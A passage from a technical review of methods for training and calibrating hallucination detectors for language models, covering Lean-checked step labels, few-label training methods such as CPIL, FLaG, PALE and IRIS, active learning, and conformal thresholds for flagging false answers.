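In the researchers' example, a proof has six steps, and step 5 makes an unjustified assumption, so steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, so R_step is 0.5. Its verdict of "incorrect" is right, so r = 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. A verifier that calls every step correct scores 0, because R_i is 0 and the verdict is wrong. One that calls every step incorrect gets only the 0.3 for its verdict. If R_step were the average of R_c and R_i instead of their product, it would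 be 0.5 for both of these last two verifiers.

### Results against human labels and final answers

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 500 updates each. The first learned from the Lean labels. The second learned from PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to problems with short answers. The third learned to solve problems, with a reward for the correct final answer. All scores in the table are percentages.

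| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Final answers | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

The columns use different measures. The LeanPRM-Bench score is the share of its 200 held-out proofs in which the verifier labels every step as the pipeline did. The PRMBench score is how often the verifier finds the first error. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. ProcessBench uses a similar average that gives more weight to the lower of the two. Balanced accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing, but responses in the wrong format count as errors, which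 probably explains part of the low scores on Hard2Verify.

The Lean labels gave the best result on four of the five tests. The IMO-GradingBench result is the most convincing, because people graded those proofs and the test is independent of the LeanPRM pipeline. The advantage was smaller when the verifier chose one of 16 proofs of the same problem. It chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time with Lean labels and 33.2% with human labels, compared with 32.4% by choosing at random.

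The comparison doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones, because LeanPRM contains full proofs and PRM800K contains solutions to short-answer problems. A fairer test would label the same proofs in several ways. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that they did not train on their own proofs with labels from a language-model judge, so they cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from training on proofs.

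ProcessBench, where the human labels did better, uses solutions of the same kind as PRM800K. It also counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas Lean rejects a step whose accompanying code leaves a gap. In a longer training run, the verifier flagged a step before the true first error in 158, then 236, then 379 ProcessBench solutions at successive checkpoints. This fits the researchers' explanation that the verifier had become stricter than the benchmark, but they have not tested it directly, and the training data changed between the first two checkpoints.

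### Valid steps in failed proofs

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) train a prover, a model that writes formal proofs, with Lean's labels for individual tactics. Lean reports which tactics caused errors. A tactic that caused none is locally sound, which means Lean's rules allow it at that point in the proof.

A locally sound tactic can still leave a goal that cannot be proved. For example, a prover asked to show that 7 is even or odd may choose to prove that it is even. Lean allows this because a proof of either half would be enough, but the remaining goal is false. In other failed proofs, every tactic is useful and only the last part is missing.

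For this reason, Kim and Yun score a sound tactic differently in successful and failed proofs. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones score −0.1. The later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on an invalid step. LeanPRM uses the same rule for its labels, so they are unsuitable as truth labels for single sentences. For example, the true sentence "Seven is prime" would be labeled "incorrect" if it came after a mistake.

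Kim and Yun added the tactic scores to the usual reward for complete proofs and trained a prover called STP-Lean. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, rose from 56.7% to 59.2%. Training with only the reward for complete proofs raised the share by 1.2 points, and training with only the tactic scores barely changed it (56.8%). On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the combined method solved 19.0%, about the same as the 19.1% before training. The step labels therefore helped only when combined with a label for the whole proof, and only on MiniF2F.

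### Coverage and cost

Lean can check any claim that someone can state in its language and prove, which in practice mostly means claims about mathematics and the behaviour of software and hardware. Guo and colleagues cite attempts to extend formal checking to tax law, legal judgments and medical reasoning. In these fields a checker can verify the reasoning but has to take the facts as assumptions. Suppose the hospital library's model writes that a patient who takes three 15 mg tablets a day exceeds a drug's daily limit of 40 mg. Lean can confirm that three 15 mg tablets add up to more than 40 mg, but the limit itself has to be confirmed by a reference work or the pharmacist. A hallucination is more likely to be in the limit than in the arithmetic.

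Checking a proof is quick but not instant. Kim and Yun allowed 15 seconds per proof. A 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer and too few returned a useful signal. A 30-second limit was sometimes worse than 10 or 15, perhaps because the shorter limits favoured short proofs. When the results are used as labels, counting every timeout as an error will mislabel long correct proofs.

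LeanPRM's pipeline produced labelled proofs for 13,940 of about 17,800 theorems (78%). Filters for wording and duplicates reduced these to 13,007, and removing formal failures left 10,634, or 60% of the theorems. Only 24% of the theorems yielded an incorrect proof, and the audit suggests that many of those proofs contain no real error at the flagged step. Each label still takes little compute, because one attempt requires two model calls and a compilation and yields about 14 labelled steps.

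These figures assume that the theorem already exists in Lean. An operator who starts from ordinary text has to translate it first. The judges accepted 58% of the statements translated by Zhang and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agent. With a translator that good and the same later losses, only about 35% of the statements would yield usable labels. With the newest translators, the share could be closer to 50%. The losses are also unlikely to be random. Claims that are hard to formalize will drop out most often, which has the same effect as discarding claims for which a search finds no evidence.

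### Transfer to claims that nobody can formalize

Formal labels would be far more useful if a detector trained on them could also judge ordinary text. Kamoi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to classify 40,000 steps, half of them incorrect, and then evaluating the models on reasoning in ordinary language. Z3 labelled 20,000 of the training steps, which came from logic puzzles written in symbols. Isabelle, another proof checker, labelled the other 20,000, which came from formal proofs about school-level word problems.

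The average AUROC on ProcessBench's human-labelled steps rose from 0.674 to 0.773 for Llama and from 0.759 to 0.858 for Qwen. The detectors were trained only on formal text, so these gains are good evidence that they transfer from formal to informal mathematics.

The evidence outside mathematics and formal logic is less consistent. For these tasks, the researchers used each detector to choose the best of seven answers and measured how often the chosen answer was right. With Llama, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.2% on HANS, a test of whether one sentence implies another, and from 74.0% to 80.0% on average across three kinds of puzzle. With Qwen, average accuracy stayed at 58.4% on two tests of implication and rose only from 69.7% to 70.7% on the puzzles. Llama started lower on most of these tasks and may have had more room to improve.

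These tasks also supply most of the information needed to answer them. The test closest to the hospital library's problem is MMLU-Pro-NoMath, a set of multiple-choice questions that cover many subjects and require little mathematics. Accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.8% with Llama and rose from 58.0% to 60.4% with Qwen. Neither change was statistically significant.

Training on labels from formal proof checkers can also make a detector too strict for ordinary text. Kamoi and colleagues describe a solution that rounds 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, which didn't affect the answer. The Llama detector scored the step 1.00 before training and 0.68 after.

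Learning to write proofs that Lean accepts does not by itself produce a good detector. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the correct proof from each of 250 pairs containing one correct and one incorrect proof. A model had to choose correctly with the proofs shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed on about 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 59.8%, and the best specialised prover on 24.4%. Some provers scored below 1%, perhaps because they favoured one position or did not follow the instructions. Similarly, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' model trained on final answers became better at solving problems but not at finding errors.

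Transfer is therefore most plausible for detectors that learn to label steps and then judge other reasoning whose premises are in the text. It is less plausible for recalled facts, because a Lean proof contains no information about whether a drug's limit is 40 mg or 60 mg. The two tasks may still share some signal, since Obeso and colleagues' probes, trained on labelled names and dates, also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. Neither Kamoi and colleagues nor Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues directly tested transfer in the other direction, by training the same probes on Lean's labels and measuring their AUROC on long factual answers.

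## Experiments that train detectors on few labels

Retrieval and proof checkers can supply thousands of labels, but some outputs suit neither method, and their labels have systematic errors that only expert checks reveal. An operator may therefore have to train a detector on a few hundred expert labels or fewer. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, and their results depend heavily on how they count the labels.

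### Measuring the effect of label count

The basic experiment trains the same detector on, say, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 labelled answers and plots its AUROC on a fixed test set against the number of labels. Each point should be an average over several random draws of training answers, because one draw of 25 may include ten incorrect answers and another only two. The experiment also needs the curve for an ordinary classifier trained on the same answers, because a method saves labels if it reaches a given AUROC with fewer labels than that classifier.

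A small test set can hide differences between detectors. TruthfulQA is a popular set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. If researchers reserve a quarter of it for testing, they have only about 204 test answers. With half of those answers correct, a measured AUROC of 0.725 has a margin of error of about ±0.07, which is larger than many of the differences between published methods.

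The stated label count often omits the validation labels, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. In *FLaG*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) kept 100 labelled answers from each dataset for validation. Training on 20% of the remaining TruthfulQA labels used about 103 more, so the true total was about 203, roughly the pharmacist's whole budget.

Choosing a layer on the test data also inflates results. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe on any of them has a true AUROC of 0.70. With 200 test answers, the best of 32 independent measurements would be about 0.78 by chance. Measurements on neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but it can still exceed the gain a paper reports. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) avoided this problem in its main results by using the last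 layer, as earlier work did, although a middle layer did better on average.

Test questions that resemble training questions can also inflate a probe's score. The POPE benchmark for vision-language models asks 9,000 yes-or-no questions about only 500 images. A random split would put questions about the same image in both sets, and a probe could do well by recognising the image. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, kept all questions about an image on the same side of the split and repeated the experiment with three random splits. They also forced the model to give both answers to each question, so that "yes" was wrong as often as "no". A probe given only the forced answer had an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

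### Turning labels into pairs

One way to get more from each label is to train on comparisons between examples. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, do this with a method called CPIL. Each example is a document, a claim about it, and a label marking the claim as supported or hallucinated. They translate the document and claim into French, Spanish and Chinese and back into English, which gives four versions, including the original, that should share one label.

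The four versions form six pairs with the same meaning. If the researchers also have a supported claim and a hallucinated claim about the same document, the versions of these two examples form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs with opposite labels. CPIL first trains a text model, DeBERTa, to represent the first kind of pair by nearby points and the second kind by distant ones. Its loss is

max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 1.5),

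where d⁺ is the distance within a same-meaning pair and d⁻ the distance within an opposite-label pair. (The paper calls d cosine similarity, but then the loss would push the wrong pairs apart.) The researchers then add a small classifier and train it and the text model on the original labels.

The extra pairs contain no new information about which claims are true. The same-meaning pairs train the detector to ignore wording, and the opposite-label pairs train it to focus on the difference between two claims about one document. Translation can also make a label wrong. If "may cause drowsiness" is translated back as "causes drowsiness", a supported claim might become unsupported.

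Lin and colleagues took their training examples from about 16,700 labelled claims released with FactCG, an earlier detector. With 1% of these claims, or about 167 labels, they had about 4,000 pairs. They tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets, and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in percent. Their scores for different numbers of labels were as follows.

| Labels used by CPIL | Average F1 |
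|---|---|
| About 33 | Close to 77.1 |
| About 167 | 79.1 |
| About 200 | Highest point of the curve |
| About 330 | 78.6 |
| From 200 to 530 | Roughly 78.6 to 79.0 |

FactCG scored 77.1 with all its training data. DeBERTa with an ordinary classifier scored 76.8 after training on about 16,000 of the same labels. On these figures, CPIL scored higher with 167 labels than the DeBERTa classifier did with almost a hundred times as many.

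One of the 11 datasets, a set of CNN news summaries, accounts for most of CPIL's advantage. With 167 labels, CPIL scored 92.0 on it and the ordinary classifier scored 70.9. Their averages on the other ten datasets were 77.9 and 77.4. With 330 labels, CPIL's average on those ten was also 77.4, so its whole advantage came from the CNN summaries. When the researchers used only one translation language, CPIL's CNN score ranged from 65.4 to 87.2 depending on the language.

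F1 may exaggerate such changes because it depends on the threshold and on how common each label is. If 90% of claims are supported and F1 is computed for supported claims, a detector that accepts everything scores 94.7. A different threshold could therefore explain part of the jump on the CNN summaries, even if the detector ranked claims no better than before. AUROCs would have shown whether the ranking improved, because they don't depend on a threshold.

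Even so, matching the ordinary classifier on ten datasets with 2% of its labels would be a large reduction in labeling. But the experiment doesn't include an ordinary classifier trained on the same 167 or 330 labels, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from pairing. The ordinary classifier might also need few labels, since simple detectors sometimes level off early, as the probes in *PARALLAX* did.

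Wang and colleagues likewise found that training on a few hundred labelled tokens per class recovered most of their detector's performance. The detector is a logistic regression that uses the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight the model gives to earlier parts of its input. Its inputs are the shares of each head's weight that go to the image, the system prompt, the user's text and the text written so far. These shares take three numbers per head, or 3,072 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When trained on all the data, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.932 across six models and four benchmarks. Several tokens can come from one caption, so a few hundred may be less evidence than they seem.

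CPIL's design affects which outputs an operator should check when trying pairing. Each opposite-label pair requires a supported and a hallucinated claim about the same document, and a random 1% of a large collection would contain few such pairs. An expert should presumably check several claims about each of a few documents, even though this covers fewer subjects.

### Adding unlabelled answers

Unlabelled answers cost almost nothing, and a detector that already has some skill can assign provisional labels to the ones it finds easiest. FLaG does a version of this. Its inputs are a model's activations and seven statistics of the answer, including its length and the average probability of its tokens. FLaG softly sorts answers into 64 groups, which are meant to capture different kinds of error, and each group has its own linear score. If πg(x) is the weight of group g for answer x and sg(x) is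 that group's score, the overall score is

s(x) = log Σ πg(x) exp(sg(x)).

In the first stage, FLaG trains on pairs of labelled answers, one correct and one incorrect, and its loss falls as the correct answer's score rises above the incorrect one's. In the second stage, it also trains on comparisons between unlabelled answers. For each group, it takes the 32 unlabelled answers that belong most clearly to that group and treats the six with the highest group scores as better than the six with the lowest. These comparisons have a small weight in the loss and can change only the groups' scoring rules.

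The table gives AUROCs for answers from LLaMA-3-8B. Lexical similarity, which needs no training labels, measures how much several sampled answers overlap in wording.

| Detector | Training labels | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | None | 0.515 | 0.776 | 0.790 | 0.627 |
| Linear probe | All | 0.707 | 0.745 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| SAPLMA | All | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.733 | 0.690 |
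| FLaG | 20%, rest unlabelled | 0.725 | 0.746 | 0.702 | 0.723 |
| FLaG | All | 0.758 | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.744 |

FLaG trained on 20% of the labels did about as well as two standard probes trained on all of them. But these results don't show that the unlabelled answers helped, because FLaG also has more inputs than the probes and a different loss, and either could account for its performance. Isolating the effect of the second stage would require a comparison with FLaG trained on the same 20% without the unlabelled answers, which Ye and colleagues don't include in their main results. They also used a single random seed, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

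The size of "20% of the labels" also varies greatly between datasets. It is about 100 training labels on TruthfulQA and about 1,500 on TriviaQA, assuming the TriviaQA experiment used the usual set of nearly 10,000 questions. The TruthfulQA result is the relevant one for a library with 200 labels, but it is also the least precisely measured.

Provisional labels can also reinforce a detector's mistakes. Suppose the library's detector wrongly gives low scores to correct answers about rarely used medicines. If those answers form a group, the second stage uses the lowest-scoring ones as examples of incorrect answers. This training lowers their scores further, and only a label from the pharmacist could correct the error.

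### Writing false answers on purpose

When incorrect answers are rare, a language model can generate more of them. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PALE, which prompts a strong model, Claude, to write a truthful answer and a false one to each training question. A filter removes poor examples, and the method requires no human labeling.

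A second model, the one whose hallucinations PALE is to detect, then reads all these answers, and PALE records its activations. It summarises the activations for truthful answers by a mean and a covariance matrix, does the same for the false answers, and keeps only the five main directions of variation in each set. A new answer's score is

δ = M(z, false) − M(z, truthful),

where z is the answer's activation vector and M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z lies from a set's mean relative to the set's spread in each direction. An answer far from the false set and close to the truthful one gets a high score. (The paper's text reads a high δ as a sign of hallucination, which contradicts its own formula.)

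PALE had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, it scored 0.837, compared with 0.737 for the best alternative. Both exceptions were with LLaMA. On TruthfulQA, PALE scored 0.732, while asking the model to evaluate its own answer scored 0.818. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, PALE scored 0.579, lower than six methods that need no training.

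On TruthfulQA, the full method, which uses both truthful and false generated answers, had an AUROC that was on average 11.7% higher than with the truthful answers alone and 39.0% higher than with the false answers alone. This fits the theoretical argument that negative examples add something true statements lack, though false answers alone worked much worse than truthful answers alone.

The main doubt about PALE is whether false answers written on request resemble a model's real mistakes. Claude's false answers may be more specific or dramatic than LLaMA's errors, and a detector could learn that difference in style. LeanPRM avoided this risk by collecting errors only from real attempts at a proof. PALE's baselines did not include the same detector trained on real, labelled answers, so the experiment does not show how many expert labels the generated ones could replace.

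The test labels may also be unreliable. The main results count an answer as truthful if it scores above 0.5 against a reference answer on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. When Ye and colleagues checked 100 labels by hand, BLEURT matched the human judgement on only 65%, while a language-model judge matched it on 99%. Li and colleagues say that PALE also beat its competitors when GPT-4o judged the answers.

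Different labels may explain some large disagreements between papers. Ye and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.728 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, while Li and colleagues report 0.486 with a different version of Qwen2.5-7B. This gap is larger than almost any gain from a new training method, so an AUROC from one paper is a poor baseline for another.

### The model's own check as a label

Srey and colleagues train a probe without correctness labels. Their method, IRIS, prompts Llama-3.1-8B to check a statement step by step and then output a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is true. This confidence becomes the training label. The probe's input is the model's activations at the end of the check, rather than those on the statement itself.

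The confidence is often wrong, so IRIS lets the probe partly overrule it. The target for each statement is

t = βỹ + (1 − β)ŷ,

where ỹ is the model's stated confidence, ŷ is the probe's current prediction, and β lies between 0 and 1. A second term in the loss makes the probe less sensitive to labels that disagree strongly with its predictions. The hope is that a probe trained on many statements will learn what the reliable judgements have in common and ignore the rest.

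Srey and colleagues also trained the same probe on true labels, which makes their experiment unusually informative. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test data | Asking the model directly | IRIS | Same probe, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (simple facts) | 87.5 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT's answers) | 60.8 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| HELM (continued Wikipedia articles) | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.8 |

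On simple facts, labels based on the model's own confidence worked almost as well as ground-truth labels. On the two sets of text written by language models, ground-truth labels improved results by another six to nine percentage points. This would be expected if the method works where the model's confidence is already accurate. When a model assigns high confidence to a false statement, the method labels it "true", and if the model makes many related errors, the probe will learn them too.

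On HaluEval2's open-domain questions, IRIS, SAPLMA and the probe with true labels all had an accuracy of exactly 93.22%, which would happen if each gave every statement the more common label. IRIS and SAPLMA also tied at 59.64% on biomedical questions, perhaps for the same reason. Unlike these accuracies, AUROCs would show whether the probes could tell true statements from false ones on these questions.

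IRIS can train on very few statements, but with 32 unlabelled True-False statements it reached 84.6% accuracy, below the 87.5% from asking the model directly. The gains from adding statements levelled off after 128. Training on 32 statements that the model wrote itself, half of them meant to be false, gave 86.3%. One of the statements meant to be false was that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", which was the company's motto for years.

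For the hospital library, a method like IRIS could provide a first detector before the pharmacist has checked any answers. Her labels would then be most useful on answers the model rated correct with high confidence, since the method can't find the mistakes among those by itself.

### Choosing which answers to label

In active learning, the learner picks the outputs that the oracle labels next. Uncertainty selection picks those with scores nearest the middle. If the detector gives three answers scores of 0.97, 0.52 and 0.08, the pharmacist checks the one at 0.52, because its label is the hardest to predict. As in the search for a threshold, this method saves fewer labels when the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap. The detector's early scores may also be uninformative, and uncertainty selection skips answers that the detector scores confidently but wrongly.

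Diversity selection picks outputs that differ from those already labeled, for example by the distance between their activations. It covers more kinds of output, including ones the detector misclassifies with high confidence, but it may use labels on unusual outputs that users rarely see.

An early experiment on hallucinations combined diversity with a search for likely errors. In *Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models that write summaries, not detectors. Three existing detectors scored each draft summary for wrong names or events, wrongly linked statements, and content missing from the source. The method then picked the draft with the highest value of

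0.33 × D − 0.67 × F,

where F is the average of the three scores, so a low F suggests hallucination, and D measures how much the draft's pattern of scores differs from the patterns of drafts already chosen. After each choice, the researchers trained the model on a reference summary of the same document, which stood in for a human correction.

The table shows FactKB scores on CNN and Daily Mail news stories after 30 such corrections, averaged over five runs. FactKB is one of the three detectors, and higher scores are better.

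| How the method chose drafts | Flan-T5 Small | Flan-T5 Base | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.8 | 69.3 | 89.7 |
| Diverse documents | 76.6 | 74.2 | 88.9 |
| Likely hallucinations | 82.3 | 77.1 | 92.8 |
| Likely and diverse hallucinations | 87.5 | 80.7 | 94.0 |

These gains are partly circular, because FactKB was used both to help choose the training examples and to score the results. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary and was not used in the selection, improved less. It rose from 13.8 with random selection to 16.6 for Flan-T5 Small, and from 19.6 to 20.1 for BART. Choosing only the most likely hallucinations sometimes did worse than random selection, for instance with BART on another news dataset. By 100 corrections, most methods performed similarly.

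Uncertainty selection has a weaker record in text generation. Xia and colleagues cite a 2022 summarization study by Tsvigun and colleagues in which it did worse than random selection. These findings don't transfer directly to detectors, because learning to judge an output is closer to classification, where active learning has a longer history. Random selection is still a sensible default for 200 labels, especially since some must be chosen at random anyway to estimate error rates.

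### New domains and new models

A detector trained on few labels could be fragile, because a small sample may contain shortcuts that work only in one domain. Most of the published transfer tests don't address this directly. Ye and colleagues report that FLaG's AUROC stayed above 0.72 whenever they moved it between models and fell only slightly when they moved it between datasets, but they seem to have trained it on all the labels in those tests. Obeso and colleagues' entity probes transferred unevenly between short and long answers, but they also had plenty of training labels.

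Methods that need no expert labels transferred reasonably well. Li and colleagues report an average of about 72% for PALE across pairs of datasets, compared with an average AUROC of 0.74 when LLaMA's training and test questions came from the same dataset. When Srey and colleagues trained IRIS on one topic and tested it on another, accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but the change varied widely between topics. On text written by the model Falcon, a probe trained on statements about cities scored 10.5 points lower than one trained on Falcon's text. A probe trained on questions about education scored 6.0 points higher on biomedical questions than the biomedical probe, which had scored only 59.6%.

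IRIS may transfer well because its probe reads the model's verdict on a statement, and the form of that verdict probably changes little between subjects, even if its reliability varies. An ordinary probe reads the activations for the statement itself, without a verdict, so IRIS's result is weak evidence about how well an ordinary probe trained on 200 expert labels would transfer.

CPIL comes closest to a real test. Lin and colleagues trained one detector on 167 labelled claims and applied it to 11 datasets, including news summaries, meetings and long answers to questions. Its average score was comparable to those of detectors trained on far more data, but its scores on individual datasets were less steady. When the researchers doubled the number of labels, F1 rose from 86.1 to 90.1 on meeting summaries but fell from 69.2 to 64.9 on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia. Without repeated draws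 of the labels, nobody can tell whether these changes come from the choice of labels or from chance in training. A good average over many domains therefore gives little assurance about any single one, and a library that borrowed such a detector would still need the pharmacist to check it on questions about medicines.

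## Setting thresholds and estimating error rates from a small labelled set

A trained detector only ranks answers. A hospital library using one still has to choose the score below which it flags answers, and it will want to know how many of the answers it accepts are wrong. Both tasks require labelled answers that were not used in training, and labelled false answers are usually scarcer than labelled true ones.

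### A threshold from ranked false answers

Suppose the library wants to catch at least 95% of false answers, so its false acceptance rate can be at most 5%. A conformal method needs only the scores of n false answers that the pharmacist has identified. The library sorts these scores from lowest to highest, uses the k-th as its threshold, and accepts a new answer only if it scores higher.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which here means that the n labelled false answers and the next false answer are equally likely to arrive in any order. The next one is then equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. In n + 1 − k of those places it scores above the threshold, so the library accepts it with probability

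(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1).

Ties can only lower this, because the library flags an answer that equals the threshold. To keep the probability at or below α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α), and because k is a whole number the library rounds up:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 19 false answers and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest score among them. A new false answer has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19. With 18, that chance is 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so the library could guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% only by flagging every answer. A 95% catch rate therefore needs at least 19 labelled false answers. By the same formula, 90% needs 9 and 99% needs 99.

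If 5% of answers are false, finding 19 false ones takes 380 random checks on average, and being 95% sure of finding that many takes about 530. In 200 checks, the pharmacist would find about ten, which is enough to guarantee a catch rate of only 91%.

In the earlier three-band example she had 60 false answers, because the model erred far more often. Accepting the high band let through 6 of the 60, a measured rate of 10%, but the formula guarantees only a rate of at most 7 in 61, or 11.5%. For a 5% guarantee, k is 58, so the library would have to accept only the top part of the high band.

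Papers differ on the rounding. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, uses scores that are higher for answers more likely to be false, so the ranking runs the other way. A false answer then goes undetected if it scores below the j-th lowest score among the n labelled false answers, which happens with probability j/(n + 1). To keep this probability at or below α, j must be (n + 1)α rounded down, but Sinha's formula rounds it up. With α = 5% and 595 labelled false answers, the difference is small, as rounding up gives a bound of 5.03% and rounding down gives 4.87%. With only ten, rounding up gives j = 1 and a bound of 9.1%, while rounding down gives j = 0, which means ten answers are too few to guarantee 5%.

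### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% false acceptance rate is an average over calibration sets, so the real rate for the library's one set may be higher. With 19 false answers, the real rate exceeds 5% whenever none of the 19 comes from the top-scoring 5% of all false answers, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The probability that the real rate exceeds 10% is 14%. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%, the library needs 59 false answers, which takes about 1,180 random queries if 5% of answers are false.

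The guarantee also does not cover how many correct answers the library will flag. Sinha tested this with a detector that compares an answer with the documents the model retrieved. Its score averages three measures: the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), a language model's estimate of whether a document implies each sentence of the answer, and a word-by-word comparison. The table shows the results for a 95% target.

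| Dataset | Source of the false answers | False answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's biographies | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The catch rate was close to 95% every time, as the theory predicts, but on HaluEval the detector also flagged every correct answer. Flagging 95% of answers at random would have been slightly better. With the target lowered to 80%, the detector still flagged 90% of the correct answers. The swapped answers were easy to spot because they had little to do with the documents.

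Two of the false rejection rates are based on few correct answers. The RAGTruth rate comes from 65 correct answers and has a 95% interval from 77% to 95%. The 50% rate for WikiBio is a very rough estimate, because about 92% of the 238 biographies contained errors, leaving at most about 19 correct ones.

With a better score, a detector can meet the same target while flagging far fewer correct answers. An ensemble of entailment models, which estimate whether one text implies another, caught 93% of HaluEval's false answers and flagged 57% of the correct ones. That is still a poor detector, but it partly separates the two groups, so Sinha's conclusion that the failure is fundamental to semantic similarity seems too strong. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught 67% of the false ones. At that catch rate, the embedding-based detector still flagged about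 78% of the correct answers.

Finally, the guarantee fails when new false answers differ from the labelled ones. On Sinha's scale, where the detector flags high scores, the swapped answers produced a threshold of 0.474. ChatGPT's false answers in HaluEval averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If those scores roughly follow a bell curve, that threshold would catch only about one in six of them.

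The pharmacist could cause the same problem by looking for false answers only among low-scoring answers. She would find 19 false answers sooner, but they would score lower than false answers in general, so the threshold would be too low. The questions may also change over time, and the next section covers thresholds that change as new labels arrive.

### Combining several scores

When errors are rare, collecting labelled correct answers takes far fewer queries than collecting labelled false ones. If 5% of answers are false, 20 random queries yield 19 correct answers on average, which is enough to cap the false rejection rate at 5% by the same ranking argument.

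Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, calibrate on correct outputs in this way, but with four scores instead of one. All four measure how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly, and one of them is semantic entropy. For each score, the method computes a conformal p-value,

(1 + number of calibration outputs at least as suspicious) / (1 + number of calibration outputs).

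A p-value of 0.02 means that only about 2% of correct outputs look as suspicious as the new one. Flagging an output whenever any of four p-values fell below 10% could flag up to 40% of correct outputs, because each score adds its own false alarms. The method therefore sorts the four p-values and uses stricter limits. For a false rejection rate of 10%, it flags the output if the smallest p-value is at most 1.2%, the second smallest at most 2.4%, the third at most 3.6%, or the largest at most 4.8%. The full rule lowers these limits slightly to allow for a finite calibration set. Two moderately suspicious scores can be enough to flag an output. For example, one with p-values of 2%, 2.2%, 30% and 50% is flagged because its second smallest p-value is below 2.4%.

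Li and colleagues tested this on four language models and two question sets, CoQA and TriviaQA. They counted a question as answered correctly if the wording of at least 18 of 20 sampled answers overlapped enough with the reference. The table shows the average share of the remaining questions that each method flagged when it also flagged 10% of the correctly answered ones.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
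|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 61.8% | 44.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 53.3% | 81.0% |
| Alpha semantic entropy (different clustering) | 65.7% | 85.0% |
| Spectral eigenvalue (graph of similarities) | 64.4% | 86.4% |
| All four combined | 65.4% | 86.7% |

The combination was never the worst of the five, and it was at most 4.4 percentage points behind the best single score for any model and question set. But averaged over both question sets, it was less than one point above the spectral score alone. Its main benefit is that an operator doesn't have to know in advance which scores will do badly.

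These results don't test the guarantee, because Li and colleagues adjusted the limits empirically to reach the 10% rate. They note that their 1,000 calibration questions are too few for their theorem, which guarantees a low false rejection rate with high probability for the particular calibration set used. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any catch rate, because the calibration set gives no information about false outputs.

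### Limiting the errors among accepted answers

A reader of the library's answers will probably care most about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which the false acceptance rate alone doesn't determine. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) control that share directly in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*. They use their method to build datasets from model-generated labels, but it works equally well for accepting answers.

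It starts with n calibration outputs, of which n₀ turn out to be wrong, and computes a conformal p-value for each new output from the wrong ones alone. A small p-value means that few known mistakes look as safe as this output. For outputs that really are wrong, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share π of m new outputs is wrong, accepting everything with a p-value up to t therefore admits about mπt wrong outputs. If that means accepting j outputs in total, about mπt/j of them are wrong. The method estimates π as (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) and accepts the largest number j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most

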